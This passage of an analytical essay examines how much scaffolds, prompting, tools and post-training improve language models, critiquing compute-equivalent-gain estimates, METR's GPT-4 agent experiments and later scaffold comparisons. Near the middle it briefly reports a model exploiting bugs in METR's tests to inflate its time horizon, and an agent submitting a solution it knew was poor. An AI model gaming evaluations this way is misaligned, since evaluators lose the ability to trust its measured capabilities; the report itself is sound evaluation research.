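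LATS has a similar problem. It is a scaffold in which a model tries many solutions, tests them, reflects on its failures and searches through the resulting tree of attempts. With LATS, GPT-3.5 solved 86.9% of HumanEval, the programming benchmark on which Aschenbrenner compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues report that this beat GPT-4, which by common estimates took ten times the compute to train. But *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, by Lifland, Becker and Campos, gives four published GPT-4 scores on that benchmark, of 67, 80, 82 and 87. LATS beats the lowest by about 20 points but falls a tenth of a point short of the highest, in which case the result no longer shows that LATS is worth at least ten times the training compute. Lifland, Becker and Campos also put the cost of an answer at about 168 times the usual, roughly double the figure in Davidson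 and colleagues' survey, and the developers of LATS confirmed the higher figure.

The retrieval result may depend heavily on the dataset used to test it. Lifland and colleagues note that the dataset with a gain of 43 closely resembled text in the training corpus. Retrieval helps when it can find a near-copy of the answer, as it did for the coding agents that fetched published fixes from GitHub. For an average task, Lifland and colleagues guess that retrieval gives a gain of about 2 and chain of thought about 3.

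### Undertrained models

When the large model in a comparison has been trained on too little text for its size, it performs worse than its compute should allow. A better-trained model would have matched the technique with less compute, so C′ is too high and the gain looks too big. The survey uses a rule of thumb that the right number of training tokens is about twice the square root of the training compute. For the largest PaLM, which used 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, that is 3.2 trillion tokens, but it was trained on only 780 billion, about a quarter of that. The 62-billion-parameter version should have had 1.1 trillion and got nearly three-quarters of that. The 9 therefore comes from comparing a fairly well-trained model with a badly undertrained one.

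In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues re-estimate the gain from chain of thought using newer models, with 52 and 175 billion parameters, which they expect were less undertrained. On seven of eight benchmarks the gain is between 1.2 and 2. On the eighth, a set of algebra problems called AQuA, it is 0.05, equivalent to shrinking the model to a twentieth of its size, even though chain of thought raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points. The larger model did worse than the smaller one on AQuA, so the fitted line slopes down and a better score corresponds to a smaller model. Davidson and colleagues call this estimate meaningless.

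The lower numbers could reflect the choice of task as well as better training, because most of these benchmarks involve less math. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), which combines results from over 100 papers with new tests of 14 models, found that chain of thought helped mainly with math and logic. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. The survey's second estimate for MMLU is 1.2. A forecaster who applied the original 9 to office work in general would probably have greatly overestimated the gain.

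### When more training doesn't help

Suppose a benchmark score rises by b points for every tenfold increase in training compute, and a technique adds g points. Then:

CEG = 10^(g/b)

Davidson and colleagues use this method for a second estimate of LATS, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 with about ten times the compute, and LATS scored 39 points higher than a simpler scaffold. The estimated compute gain is therefore 10^(39/15), or about 400. If the two models had been 10 points apart, the same 39 points would have given nearly 8,000. As the gap between the models approaches zero, the estimate grows without limit, even if the technique improves the score only slightly.

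On MATH, a set of high school competition problems, the 8-billion-parameter version of Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which implies that its fine-tuning was equivalent to at least 67 times more training compute. Fitting a line to PaLM's scores instead gives 1,700 times for the same fine-tuning, and 1.2 million times when Minerva also takes a majority vote over many answers. Davidson and colleagues describe some of these estimates as implausibly high. On GSM8K, where PaLM improved faster with size, the estimate for fine-tuning and voting together is 6 times.

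Toolformer's date questions are an extreme case. One example is what day of the week it was 30 days ago, which nobody can answer without knowing today's date. Toolformer, which has a calendar, scored 27.3%, compared with 3.9% for GPT-J and 0.8% for GPT-3. Extra training can't tell a model what day it is, so the "over 20" for this test is true, but "over a million" would be true as well. Chain of thought is inherently prone to the same problem because, according to Wei and colleagues, it helps most on hard tasks where scores have barely risen with scale. Any improvement on those tasks converts into a huge multiple of training compute.

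The gain also varies with model size. For chain of thought on GSM8K, it is below 1 for the smallest PaLM and above 9 for the middle one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore redefines the CEG as a function of compute. In its experiments on training methods, switching from an older network design to the transformer was equivalent to using 7.9 times the compute at one level of performance and 29 times at a better one. The experiments also showed that combined improvements can yield much less than the product of their separate gains.

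The CEG isn't defined for many agents. The survey describes one system that learned to gather items in Minecraft by writing and saving its own code, and another that planned and ran chemical experiments with lab robots. A bare model can't do either task, so there is no curve of performance against training compute to measure the gain on. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a then-hypothetical GPT-6 without internet access, which would probably still do worse than a GPT-4 with access on tasks that require acting on the internet. They conclude that the CEG has "serious flaws" and tentatively recommend following raw performance instead. This gap is a problem for Aschenbrenner's purposes because a remote worker mostly does things that a chatbot without tools cannot attempt.

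Davidson and colleagues raise most of these objections in their own limitations section and say that they lack high confidence in any single estimate, but they still think the estimates are informative taken together. That would be convincing if the errors were random, but most of the errors above inflate the estimates, though some have the opposite effect because many of the figures are lower bounds. The survey is good evidence that a technique that takes little compute can improve performance on the right task as much as a tenfold or greater increase in training compute, but it is weak evidence about the gain on the average task.

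### What newer models do without being asked

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a forecast that relies on the survey, notes that nearly all the techniques in it date from 2022 and 2023. Since then, developers have trained much of the behavior these techniques produce into their models. Wei and colleagues saw gains from chain of thought only at around 100 billion parameters. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the necessary size keeps falling as developers fine-tune models to reason this way. Reasoning models work in steps without being asked to, and some adjust how long they reason. Prompting these models for steps as well can lower their accuracy. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) cites psychology tasks on which it did so by up to 36.3%.

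Tools have become standard too, and they still matter. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) includes a model working without tools, a case Liu and Han left out. The models built machine-learning systems for past competitions. In one condition, a model received a description of the data, wrote a complete program and got back any error messages. In the other, it could open the files, run code and debug as it went. Giving the model these tools produced by far the largest improvement measured in the study.

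Adding a tree search, the main idea of LATS, did not improve the results. Over 24 hours, four ways of choosing which earlier attempt to build on scored within 2.7 percentile points of each other, a difference within the margin of error. A single long session in which the model made these choices itself won medals more often than any of the four. An elaborate harness came out ahead on average only with a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, and that lead was also within the margin of error. These tasks are much longer than HumanEval's, so this is not a retest of LATS, but it suggests that training has replaced much of what such scaffolds did in 2023. A forecaster who starts from a 2026 reasoning model with a command line has already counted most of the survey's gains from prompts and tools.

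Epoch AI says in *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* that pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act, but that later stages can now use a significant amount. Gains that required a thousandth of a training run's compute in 2023 may have successors that require much more.

Training may not be able to replace every scaffold, however. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports attempts to train models to do alone what a model of the same size did with a scaffold. They fell short each time, though larger models, longer chains of thought and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. The paper also gives a theoretical reason. Under an assumption from complexity theory, a scaffold that runs a search can solve problems that no model of the kind studied can solve with only a short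 chain of thought.

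## One GPT-4 base model under successive improvements

Besides Davidson and colleagues' survey, Aschenbrenner relied on a single experiment, which METR published in March 2024. METR ran all the agents itself on the same tasks and built its main series of agents on one base model, GPT-4, so any difference between those agents had to come from changes made after pretraining.

METR wanted to know how much safety margin to add when it tests a model for dangerous abilities. A model that fails the tests today might pass them after its developer trains it a little more, or after somebody steals it and builds better software around it.

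### Three versions of GPT-4 and four scaffolds

The three versions were the raw base model, the model OpenAI released in March 2023, and its June 2023 update. METR left out GPT-4 Turbo because it probably had a different base model.

METR's simplest scaffold, "basic", gives the model a short prompt and lets it run commands and Python code. "Chat" does this through OpenAI's chat format. "All tools" adds tools for structured reasoning, editing files, browsing the web and looking at images, and reworks the prompts. The most elaborate, "all tools + RM", has the model propose eight actions at every step and carries out the one a reward model rates highest. METR made the reward model by fine-tuning a copy of the same model on 8,947 human ratings of actions, so this scaffold involves some training.

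The 195 tasks came in 12 families, some from METR and others from public benchmarks. The tasks included repairing a broken server, building a small web service, and keeping a program running while another program tried to shut it down. METR had not used any of the tasks to develop its agents. Three families of question-answering tasks carried 55% of the weight, which METR admits is too much.

Each attempt had a budget of 500,000 tokens, counting the whole prompt again at every step. METR meant this to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needed. Success rates had stopped rising before attempts reached that limit, so a larger budget alone would probably not have prevented many of the failures.

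### Most of the gain came from OpenAI

| Version of GPT-4 | Scaffold | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Basic | 5 ± 2% |
| March 2023 | Basic | about 20% |
| June 2023 | Basic | 30 ± 6% |
| June 2023 | All tools + RM | 38 ± 6% |

*From GPT-4 to AGI* quotes the March 2023 figure. By METR's count, OpenAI's post-training added 26 points (the rounded scores differ by 25) and METR's own work added 8. So about three-quarters of the rise came from OpenAI's post-training, and the rest came from better prompts, more tools and the reward model.

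The 8-point gain was not statistically significant. METR calculated its 95% intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the tasks and measuring how much the score varies. If the errors in the last two scores were independent, the true gain from METR's work would lie between about zero and 16 points, but they aren't quite independent because both agents attempted the same tasks. The results are compatible with scaffolding having no effect, and also with it having more than half the effect of post-training.

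For comparison, METR also ran its best scaffold on GPT-3.5 Turbo. On these tasks, moving up roughly one model generation, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, raised the score by about as much as the 26 points gained from OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4.

Aschenbrenner's summary goes from 20% at release to "nearly 40%", which is accurate but combines the June update and METR's work into one step. OpenAI's further training accounted for 10 of the roughly 18 points in that step. A reader who thinks of unhobbling mainly as giving a model tools would misunderstand the gain.

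He was consistent, since he counts post-training as unhobbling, but the size of unhobbling's effect in this experiment depends almost entirely on that choice. Unhobbling multiplied GPT-4's success rate by more than seven if post-training is included, but added 8 points that might be noise if it is excluded.

### What the base model was missing

The base model that scored 5% had the same command line and Python as the June version that scored 30% in the basic scaffold, so a difference in tools can't explain the 25-point gap. Like Liu and Han's comparison, the experiment did not include a model without tools.

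The remaining possibilities are latent ability and missing skill. METR gave the base model a prompt with a few examples of how an agent behaves, but spent only a day or two improving it and thinks better results were likely possible. If a good prompt could have lifted the base model to 20%, OpenAI's training up to the March release mostly brought out an ability that was already there. If weeks of work on the prompt had left it at 5%, the training probably taught the model something new. METR points out that a better prompt would shrink the measured gap but would also count as effort to draw out the model's abilities. Aschenbrenner's category of unhobbling would include a gain from better prompting under any definition.

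The choice of tasks may also have exaggerated the gaps. METR picked tasks that it expected to be informative about these agents. For some task families, it first tried an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo and kept the family only if the agent sometimes succeeded. A suite with a more even spread of difficulty might have shown smaller differences.

Other limitations could have led METR to underestimate the gains. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public interface, which allowed training on examples but not reinforcement learning. It also skipped some obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the model on human demonstrations. And OpenAI may already have trained GPT-4 on tasks like METR's, in which case there could be more room for easy gains in other areas, including dangerous abilities.

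METR also developed its techniques mainly on GPT-4 and then applied them to GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo might have done better if METR had put equal work into developing techniques for it. The gap between the two models would then be smaller, and the gain from OpenAI's post-training would be larger than that gap.

A badly prompted base model makes OpenAI's share of the credit look too large, and METR's limited access to GPT-4 makes the share of later improvements look too small, so the true contribution of post-training may well be less than three-quarters. METR concluded only tentatively that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once somebody has competently fine-tuned it to act as an agent, and it still expected "substantial headroom".

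### Scaffolds that made GPT-4 worse

METR also tried two open-source scaffolds with the same model: an August 2023 version of AutoGPT, a popular early agent, and an implementation of ReAct, a loop in which the model reasons, acts and looks at the result. Both did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold. The ReAct agent did very poorly until METR added its own code for running commands, which cut off overlong output and stopped commands that ran for too long.

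So a scaffold can hobble a model, and a large gain from a new scaffold may partly reflect how bad the old one was. If METR had started from AutoGPT, its final scaffold would have appeared to add more than 8 points, even though the final agent would have been the same.

METR would have liked to include stronger competing methods, but few fit its rules. For example, the tree search method LATS assumes that the agent can submit several answers and get feedback on each, but METR's tasks, like many real jobs, allowed only one submission.

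### Claude Code and Codex against a simple loop

By 2025, developers were selling coding agents with scaffolds tuned for their own models. People reasonably suspected that METR was underestimating these models by testing them in its own, plainer scaffolds. METR now mostly reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. If the suspicion was right, running the models in Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex would lengthen their time horizons.

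When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it measured a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes in its own scaffold but estimated less than an hour in the Codex scaffold. The comparison is preliminary because the two figures came from somewhat different sets of tasks. A simple scaffold that condensed the conversation when it grew too long also seemed to do worse than METR's own.

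In February 2026, METR made a more careful comparison with two models. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, by then one of METR's standard scaffolds. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a METR scaffold in which one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and several more rate them. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, which is about even. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe but is not statistically significant.

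METR worried that Claude Code needed a larger budget, because its score was still climbing near the limit of 8 million tokens. Raising the limit to 32 million barely changed the time horizon. METR also concedes that its versions of both products were rough. It says a model trained specifically for Codex might do better with it than GPT-5 did, but doubts that the time horizon would more than double.

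The transcripts suggest that the products had no advantage because software companies build them for people who check in and correct the agent, and METR's tests have no such person. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, though no user was there to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code wrote itself a four-step plan, realized at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. The comparison may therefore miss much of what customers pay for.

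Small changes to METR's own setup have had small effects on its results. In January 2026, METR reported on its move to new testing software, which used different scaffolds and prompts. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old setup, where o3's time horizon was 94 minutes, compared with 78 in the new one. On a larger set of tasks, o3's time horizons in the two setups were 116 and 119 minutes, and the results for GPT-4o and a third model also hardly differed.

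METR no longer requires the same scaffold for every model. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR tests scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex, on a small set of development tasks, then chooses one for the model before running the main test.

Scaffolds may also affect how often models cheat. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and caught it exploiting bugs in the tests more often than any other public model METR had run in ReAct. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers neither number reliable and believes a scaffold's prompts can influence the rate of cheating, so a scaffold that seemed to improve a model like this might only have made it cheat more.

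### Whether scaffolding adds less than it did

Others have since found much the same as METR. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran 80 private coding tasks with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each in its developer's scaffold and in a neutral one. Opus scored 1.25 points lower in its developer's scaffold and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher, both well within the margin of error. But the results for Opus varied by task type. It scored 9 points lower in Anthropic's scaffold on repository tasks and nearly 24 points higher on contest problems. Arjmandi grouped the tasks after seeing the results, so someone needs to replicate this difference before anyone relies on it.

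Liu and Han cite a study that held the model fixed across 35 consecutive releases of a single scaffold. The score did not improve significantly, while token use nearly doubled. This is probably the most direct evidence on whether scaffolds are still improving, although it covers only one product.

The main evidence on the other side comes from Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analyzed a public leaderboard covering 18 models. After controlling for price and benchmark, they found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did. In the strongest cases, switching scaffolds made a model about 100 times cheaper to run at the same accuracy, a saving they compare to two years of falling AI prices.

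Their result conflicts with METR's less than it seems to. Much of it concerns cost, and scaffolds do differ in cost. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) found up to a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task between three scaffolds whose success rates were within 8 points of each other. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues also mostly compared one general-purpose scaffold with others built for a particular benchmark. Most of the specialized scaffolds raised accuracy, but they may be overfitted to their benchmarks, and a remote worker would have to handle tasks that nobody had built a scaffold for.

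For a strong model that already has a command line, a more elaborate scaffold now seems to add little to the success rate on tasks it does alone. It is harder to show that the benefit has declined, because the 8-point gain METR found in 2024 was not significant, and its later tests compared commercial products with its own scaffolds rather than repeating the old experiment. Weaker models may still benefit. Liu and Han cite a case where better context handling nearly doubled the score of a small model limited to 20,000 tokens of context.

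Some of the gain may also have moved into post-training. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could train its models inside Claude Code while adjusting Claude Code to suit them, though their data can't show whether it does. Liu and Han cite evidence that such training can make a model dependent on its scaffold. Models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when researchers moved them to another, while the base models' scores varied far less. Splitting such a gain between training and scaffolding, as METR did for GPT-4, would be much harder, because neither would contribute as much without the other.

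## A yearly rate for these gains, and whether they run out

Forecasters can do little with a list of past gains until someone dates the gains. Lifland, Becker and Campos did this for SaferAI, which assesses the risks of advanced AI. After a developer releases a model for anyone to download, or a thief copies it, other people can keep building better tools and prompts around it for years. A risk assessment therefore needs a rough estimate of how capable the same model will be after those improvements.

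Lifland and colleagues estimated that post-training enhancements had been adding the equivalent of about one order of magnitude of training compute a year. That is as much as Aschenbrenner's trends for physical compute and algorithmic efficiency combined, a total that excludes unhobbling.

### Turning a list into a trend

They started with the techniques in the survey by Davidson and colleagues, added several more, and marked most of the gains down to reflect an "average task". They treated five kinds of task as the most important, and a technique that helped with two of them got two-fifths of its gain. The gain of 20 from a web browser on question answering therefore became 8. (This rule is generous. A gain of 20 on two-fifths of tasks and nothing on the rest averages out, in orders of magnitude, to a little over 3.)

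Techniques of the same type often do the same job, so their gains shouldn't simply multiply. A model that can already search the web benefits less from a second way of looking things up. Lifland and colleagues therefore shrink the smaller gain with an exponent between 0 and 1 before multiplying. For tools, they combine the browser (8), retrieval from a text database (2) and Toolformer (7):

8 × 2^0.2 × 7^0.3 ≈ 16

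By October 2023, the totals were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. To combine the five types, they sort the totals from largest to smallest and raise each to a falling power of a constant, M:

total gain = 169 × 161^M × 45^(M²) × 44^(M³) × 16^(M⁴)

If M is 1, the gains multiply fully, and if M is 0, only the largest counts. They chose 0.6, partly by trying a few combinations and seeing what looked right. In orders of magnitude, the powers become multipliers:

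2.23 + 0.6 × 2.21 + 0.36 × 1.65 + 0.216 × 1.64 + 0.13 × 1.20 ≈ 4.7

That is about 45,000 times the training compute. The 4.7 and the other totals below are calculated from their table. The yearly trends are their own figures.

| M | Total by October 2023 (OOMs) | Fitted trend (OOMs a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.45 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 (gains multiply fully) | 8.9 | not given |

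They consider every value from 0.3 to 0.8 defensible, and between those two the total changes by a factor of about 2,000.

The formula also weights each type by its rank. Doubling the total for data doubles the overall gain, while doubling the total for tools raises it by only 9%. This weighting seems nearly backwards for a remote worker, who can do very little without tools.

### How solid the yearly rate is

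Lifland and colleagues ask readers not to take the rate too seriously, and their table gives plenty of reasons to agree.

The gains don't arrive at a steady pace. The first entry, from May 2020, is putting a few solved examples in the prompt, an estimated 26-fold gain (1.4 OOMs). The next is from October 2021. About three-quarters of the total rise to 4.7 OOMs comes in the ten months to July 2022, so the fitted line mostly reflects one busy period of publication.

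Part of that burst looks like a bookkeeping error. In July 2022 the total for data jumps from 30 to 134 because of a method with an exponent of 0, which by their own rule should leave the total unchanged. Without that jump, the total would have ended at 38 instead of 169.

They also define an enhancement as something that uses at most 100 times the usual compute per answer. Verification, which grades 100 candidate answers, uses 200 times the usual compute, and the LATS scaffold uses about 160 times. If one drops both, along with a later grading method that builds on verification, and corrects the total for data, the overall gain at M = 0.6 falls from 4.7 OOMs to 3.3. The average rise since May 2020 falls from 0.95 OOMs a year to 0.55, which is still about as fast as Aschenbrenner's trend for algorithmic efficiency.

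There are also errors in the other direction, because the table omits techniques they didn't find and techniques whose value can't be expressed as training compute. They expect the biases to roughly cancel out, but offer no calculation to support this.

The choice of M is probably the weakest part, because researchers had rarely measured techniques both separately and together. On HotpotQA, the ReAct loop improved performance as much as about 4 times the training compute would, and LATS as much as about 400 times. Together they were equivalent to about 1,850 times, slightly more than the product of the separate gains, 1,600. This surprised Lifland and colleagues, who had assumed that LATS made ReAct redundant.

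Other cases suggest more overlap. Davidson and colleagues reproduce results from AlphaCode, a 2022 system that wrote thousands of candidate programs for each problem and submitted ten. Its developers added six techniques, one after another, to a billion-parameter model. The share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2% overall, but three of the six slightly lowered it. For Minerva, adding a majority vote to the fine-tuning raised the estimated gain from 5 to 6 on grade-school math and from 5 to 12 on a set of science and math questions. Using a single value of M for every task and pair of techniques is a simplification, and the evidence so far doesn't favor any particular value.

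### A supply that runs out or one that refills

Even an accurate rate for 2020 to 2023 would only help with forecasting if the source of the gains lasts.

There are good reasons to think the yearly rate won't last. Aschenbrenner calls unhobblings "likely finite", although *From GPT-4 to AGI* otherwise expects no hard limit to algorithmic progress in the coming decade. A developer can give a model a web browser only once, although the browser may get better. Davidson and colleagues suspect that majority voting and picking the best of many answers are one-time gains, because both ideas are obvious and there may not be a much better way to choose an answer.

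A model's weakness also limits how much enhancements can improve it. Lifland and colleagues think it practically impossible to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming through enhancements alone, which caps GPT-2's gain on that task at less than 4 OOMs. Their formula gives 4.7 OOMs. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, because 4.7 is for an average task and combines results from many models, most far larger than GPT-2. But the gap means that nobody should apply the total to a single model, as an assessment of a stolen model would require.

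The formula itself limits the total gain. With M at 0.6, the multipliers (1, 0.6, 0.36 and so on) can never add up to more than 2.5, however many new types of enhancement people invent. The largest type is worth 2.2 OOMs, so the total can't exceed 5.6 OOMs unless somebody improves that type or finds a larger one. On these assumptions, all further modest types of enhancement would together add less than 1 OOM.

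Many techniques, including chain-of-thought prompting and Toolformer, work only on larger models. Davidson and colleagues infer that new enhancements will become usable as models grow. If so, these gains would recur with each generation of models, and no one could have predicted GPT-4's handicaps from a list of GPT-2's.

Harder tasks also expose new limits. A lack of long-term memory matters little for a chatbot that answers in one paragraph, but it may be a serious handicap for an agent three weeks into a project. On this view, developers keep finding hobbles because they keep giving models harder tasks.

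A third possibility is that developers train models to do what scaffolds used to do for them. The improvement would remain, but comparing the same model with and without a scaffold would no longer show it. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts this for systems in which several copies of a model share a task. Its main example is Anthropic's Claude Research, which beat a single Claude Opus 4 by 90% on an internal test while using 3.75 times as many tokens. Anthropic had written the division of labor into the prompt, including each copy's role and how many copies to start.

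Epoch AI doubts that such prompts will last, because GPT-4 users had to write "let's think step by step" until later training made that unnecessary. It expects developers to use some of their growing compute to train copies of a model to work together. A model that has learned to divide up work could also decide how many copies a task needs, which someone writing a fixed prompt can't know in advance. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* calls this shift from prompting to training "internalization" and extends the idea to planning, tool use, checking and recovery from errors.

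### The same three years, and then three more

Past growth in these gains does little to settle whether they will run out. Suppose researchers measure the gap between a model with every known technique and the same model without them, and the gap grows by roughly one order of magnitude a year for three years.

If the supply of gains is finite, there might have been 5 OOMs to find at the start, with developers finding a quarter of what remains each year. If the supply refills, new models and harder tasks might add another OOM every year. If new models absorb the gains, developers also find 1 OOM a year, but from the fourth year on they train each new model to do everything that older scaffolds did, so only the latest year's techniques still help from outside the model.

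| | Gap in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 6 | Total gain by year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite supply | 1.25 | 2.19 | 2.89 | 4.11 | 4.11 |
| Refilled supply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Absorption into training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

The rows differ by at most 0.25 OOMs over the first three years. That is less than a factor of two, which is too small to detect with an estimate like SaferAI's. Over the next three years, the finite supply adds a factor of about 17, while the refilled supply adds a factor of 1,000.

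In the last row, the gap falls by two-thirds while progress continues at full speed, so a forecaster watching only the gap would conclude that unhobbling was over. If the supply of unhobbling gains is finite, the gap levels off but doesn't shrink, because limits that developers have removed stay removed. A shrinking gap means either that the plain model has caught up or that scores are too close to the test's maximum to show further gains.

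### Old tests and newer models

On older benchmarks, the gap has shrunk. In *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to run scaffolds that divide a task among several copies of a model. They compared the results with those originally published for ChatGPT. Because scores near 100% leave little room for improvement, the last column gives the share of the single model's failures that the team of copies eliminated, calculated from the paper's scores.

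| Benchmark | ChatGPT, alone and as a team | Gemini 2.0 Flash, alone and as a team | Share of failures eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 67.0% and 87.7% | 90.2% and 93.2% | 63%, then 31% |
| MBPP (programming) | 52.2% and 68.2% | 79.6% and 80.8% | 33%, then 6% |
| GSM8K (math) | 77% and 85% | 93.8% and 94.6% | 35%, then 13% |

The benefit fell by at least half even after allowing for the limited room to improve on saturated tests, so saturation can't be the whole explanation. Some of the drop may come from who ran the tests, since inventors tend to report their better results. On AIME, the hardest math set in the study, the teams still consistently did better, though they read about 220 times as many tokens.

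The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks a similar gap on SWE-bench, between the best model in a minimal scaffold and the best available agent. The gap peaked in late 2024, when scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Until then, new models in the minimal scaffold had not matched the previous generation's best agent. The gap shows signs of narrowing in the institute's latest tests, which run to October 2025. The institute can't tell whether scaffolds have become less useful, the benchmark is nearly saturated, or scaffold builders need time to catch up with new models.

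All of this fits absorption better than exhaustion, since the plain models improved so much. It doesn't prove that developers trained on the scaffolds' methods, because a larger or better-trained model might also need less help. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar 1* provides some more direct evidence that they did. It reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro write plans in their reasoning, then follow and adapt them, without a scaffold that tells them to.

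*AgencyBench* (2026) found that proprietary models did best in their own developers' frameworks, which suggests that the developers had fitted the models to the frameworks or the frameworks to the models. Two open models, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, improved by 10.6% and 8.6% in Anthropic's framework, perhaps because their developers had trained them on its conventions. But that comparison covered only ten scenarios, and METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no advantage for Anthropic's and OpenAI's own frameworks.

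### New tasks

If new gains replace those already used up, scaffolds should still help strong models when the work is hard enough. Starace (2026) tested this in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, with a preregistered prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. He ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning.

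The prediction failed. On the easier tasks, changing the scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.7's score by only 3 points, after Starace excluded runs spoiled by a software fault. On the harder tasks, it moved the score by 28 points, more than it did for the smaller Claude models. GPT-5.5 is also a leading model, but its score moved by only 6 points on the harder tasks, so capability alone doesn't predict the effect.

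Two features of the experiment weaken it as evidence that new gains keep becoming available. The simplest scaffold used a different web tool from the other two, so part of the gap may reflect the tool. More importantly, Starace left every model's reasoning mode off to control costs. Both of the more elaborate scaffolds make the model plan before it acts, which a reasoning model might well have done unprompted. Some of the 28 points may therefore come from fixing an old limitation that the experiment reintroduced by leaving reasoning off.

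*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) has stronger evidence, from October 2026. It compares two nearly identical prompts for an agent built on OpenAI's Codex. The modified prompt, stop-and-report, raised the average score in all four setups on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and in seven of eight comparisons on mazes. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the changes were small and mixed. Developer-written procedures still helped GPT-5.6 Sol on the puzzles, although the agent already had the information and tools to work out such procedures itself, so this 2026 model had a latent ability in the sense used earlier.

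So new gains do seem to replace those already used up, at least on tasks unlike those that developers have trained for, but nobody has shown that they arrive at anything like 1 OOM a year. The ARC-AGI-3 gains also required extra tokens, and a better score on a puzzle game can't be converted into an equivalent increase in training compute without a curve relating scores to compute.

### One model, many scaffolds

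Testing a fixed model with successive scaffold releases shows whether its supply of unhobbling gains has run out. *Don't Blame the LLM* (Vaughan, 2026) gives the figures for the study Liu and Han cite, which covered 35 releases of the Qwen Code scaffold. The share of 50 SWE-bench tasks solved varied between 23% and 39%, with no significant upward trend. That result is expected if each model has a finite supply of gains, but also if the supply refills when new models arrive. It mainly counts against SaferAI's original worry that people could keep improving an old model indefinitely by releasing new software around it.

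Other studies found unused ability in models that already had good scaffolds. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five leading open-source scaffolds, all running GPT-4o, on 300 repository bugs. The best scaffold solved 147, but the five solved 184 between them. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), each task in the updated CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, was solved by at least one scaffold for both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4.

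Those totals overstate what a better scaffold could achieve. Five attempts will solve more tasks than one even if all five use the same scaffold, and Liu and Han found that repeating a run changed about as many outcomes on hard tasks as switching scaffolds did. The totals also assume that someone can tell which of the five patches works. Still, the choice of scaffold changes how a model goes about a task. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* reports that Opus 4.5 inspected images at a rate of 3% in Claude Code and 62% in another scaffold. It concludes that the effects of model and scaffold are "not cleanly separable", which makes it hard to give unhobbling its own yearly rate.

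Absorption is also incomplete in the area where Epoch AI predicted it. According to Anthropic, agents now work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a defined request and result, but they still struggle to work with each other as long-lived colleagues.

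## Reasoning models and the largest measured gain

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner suggested that a little reinforcement learning might let models use far more thinking time. Three months later, OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, which scored among the top 500 students in the United States on a qualifier for the national mathematics olympiad. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, o1's results improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more thinking time per problem. OpenAI called the training "highly data-efficient", which is close to what Aschenbrenner had suggested.

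Users had been prompting models to write out their steps since 2022. With o1, OpenAI trained the model on whether its steps led to the right answer.

### How reasoning training works

Developers need a model that can already solve some problems, and a large set of problems whose answers a computer can check, such as math questions with a known result or programming tasks with tests. OpenAI hasn't published o1's exact recipe, but Cai, Fang and colleagues describe the usual open method in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026):

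1. The model attempts one problem several times. Its attempts differ because it picks each token partly at random.
2. A program checks the final answers and gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training software compares each attempt with the group's average.
4. It then adjusts the model so that the better attempts become more likely and the worse ones less likely.
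5. The adjusted model moves on to other problems, and the cycle repeats.

The comparison in step 3 is a short formula:

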